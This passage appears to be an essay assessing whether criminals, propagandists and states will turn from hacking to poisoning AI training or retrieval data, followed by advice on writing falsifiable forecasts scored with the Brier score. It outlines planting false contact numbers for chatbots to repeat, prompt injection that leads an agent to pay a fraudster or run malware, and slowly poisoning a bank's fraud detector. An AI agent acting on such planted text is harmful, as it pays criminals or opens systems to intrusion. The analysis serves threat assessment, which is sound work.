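Models' use of the open web is a much better reason to expect retrieval poisoning than training-data poisoning. A fraudster who plants a false customer-service number on a web page can check the next day whether the chatbot gives it out, and rewrite the page if it doesn't.

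AI agents are the strongest reason to expect criminals in particular to change their methods. If a chatbot gives out a fraudster's phone number, a person still has to call it, but an agent might pay the fraudster's invoice by itself. This would be retrieval poisoning or prompt injection, and if the planted text makes the agent run a malicious program, the result is an intrusion. A criminal could adopt this method and still steal passwords as before. The NCSC expects this, describing prompt injection as a way into wider systems.

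The difficulty of detecting poisoning matters most for private models that somebody could exploit repeatedly. If a bank's fraud detector ignored transfers of a certain kind, a thief could keep making them for months. An outsider would first have to influence what the detector learns, perhaps by making many small transfers that the bank comes to accept as normal, or by breaking in and editing the records. Poisoning that is hard to detect is less useful to an extortionist, who needs the victim to know about the damage and believe the extortionist caused it. It can also be a problem for the attacker, who may be no better than the bank at telling whether the poisoning had any effect.

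The objections to the idea that attackers will turn to data poisoning are weakest for propagandists. They can wait, their budgets often don't depend on sales, and they publish the material for human readers anyway, so any effect on a language model costs them almost nothing extra. But more data poisoning by propagandists wouldn't mean that anyone had given up hacking.

Intrusion is also becoming easier for most criminals, which gives them less reason to turn to poisoning. According to the NCSC, attackers now begin exploiting a software flaw within days of its disclosure, and AI will almost certainly shorten this time. The NCSC also expects criminals to sell AI hacking tools as a service, which would help beginners.

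The NCSC's assessment contains one argument in favour of substitution. The NCSC predicts a growing divide between organisations that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that don't. If the best-defended organisations become much harder to break into, attackers who are set on those targets will have more reason to corrupt the data they rely on. An ordinary ransomware gang can choose a weaker victim, but a state that wants to disable a rival's air defences can't. States can also wait longer for results, so substitution seems most plausible in sabotage by states. Spies have less reason to switch, because poisoning a model doesn't usually give them the secrets they are after.

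### How to write a forecast that can fail

A useful forecast specifies in advance what would count against it. Gartner's forecast was almost certain to come true, and a forecast that attacks "could increase" next year is consistent with any outcome.

The forecaster first has to choose between the things that "shift" can mean, since a rise in the number of attacks, a rise in poisoning's share and a move away from intrusion each need different evidence. The simplest forecast is about whether a certain kind of case will become public. For example:

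*Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, an outsider will corrupt the training data of a model in commercial use and change its behaviour. The developer, a court or a government agency will confirm this publicly by 31 December 2029. Researchers' demonstrations, planted search results and prompt injection don't count. Probability: 15%.*

The 15% is only an example. The extra year allows for slow detection, but a well-hidden backdoor could go unnoticed for longer. The forecast therefore covers confirmed cases, and we would learn little from it about hidden ones. Someone also has to decide borderline cases, preferably someone the forecaster has named in advance and who doesn't sell AI security.

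A probability makes it possible to score the result. One common method, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no case is confirmed, a forecast of 15% scores 0.0225 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36. If one is confirmed, they score 0.7225 and 0.16. A single result proves little, because things with a 15% chance do sometimes happen, but after twenty or thirty forecasts it becomes fairly clear who knows what they are talking about.

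A forecast about poisoning's share of attacks also needs a source for the counts. Gartner could have named a public incident database, counted the entries for 2019 and predicted the share for 2022, with poisoning, model theft and evasion listed separately. It would also have needed to set a minimum number of entries, because if a database records only ten attacks on AI in a year, three cases make 30%, and one more or fewer changes the result by about ten percentage points. The forecaster should also say how the forecast will be judged if the database closes or if its definitions change, as NIST's did between editions of its taxonomy.

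Substitution is the hardest to forecast, because somebody has to follow particular attackers. A forecaster could list 30 extortion groups that were active in 2026 and predict how many will, by the end of 2028, have both named at most half as many victims as before and carried out a confirmed poisoning attack. Gangs often break up or change their names, so the forecaster would also have to specify who decides whether a new group is an old one.
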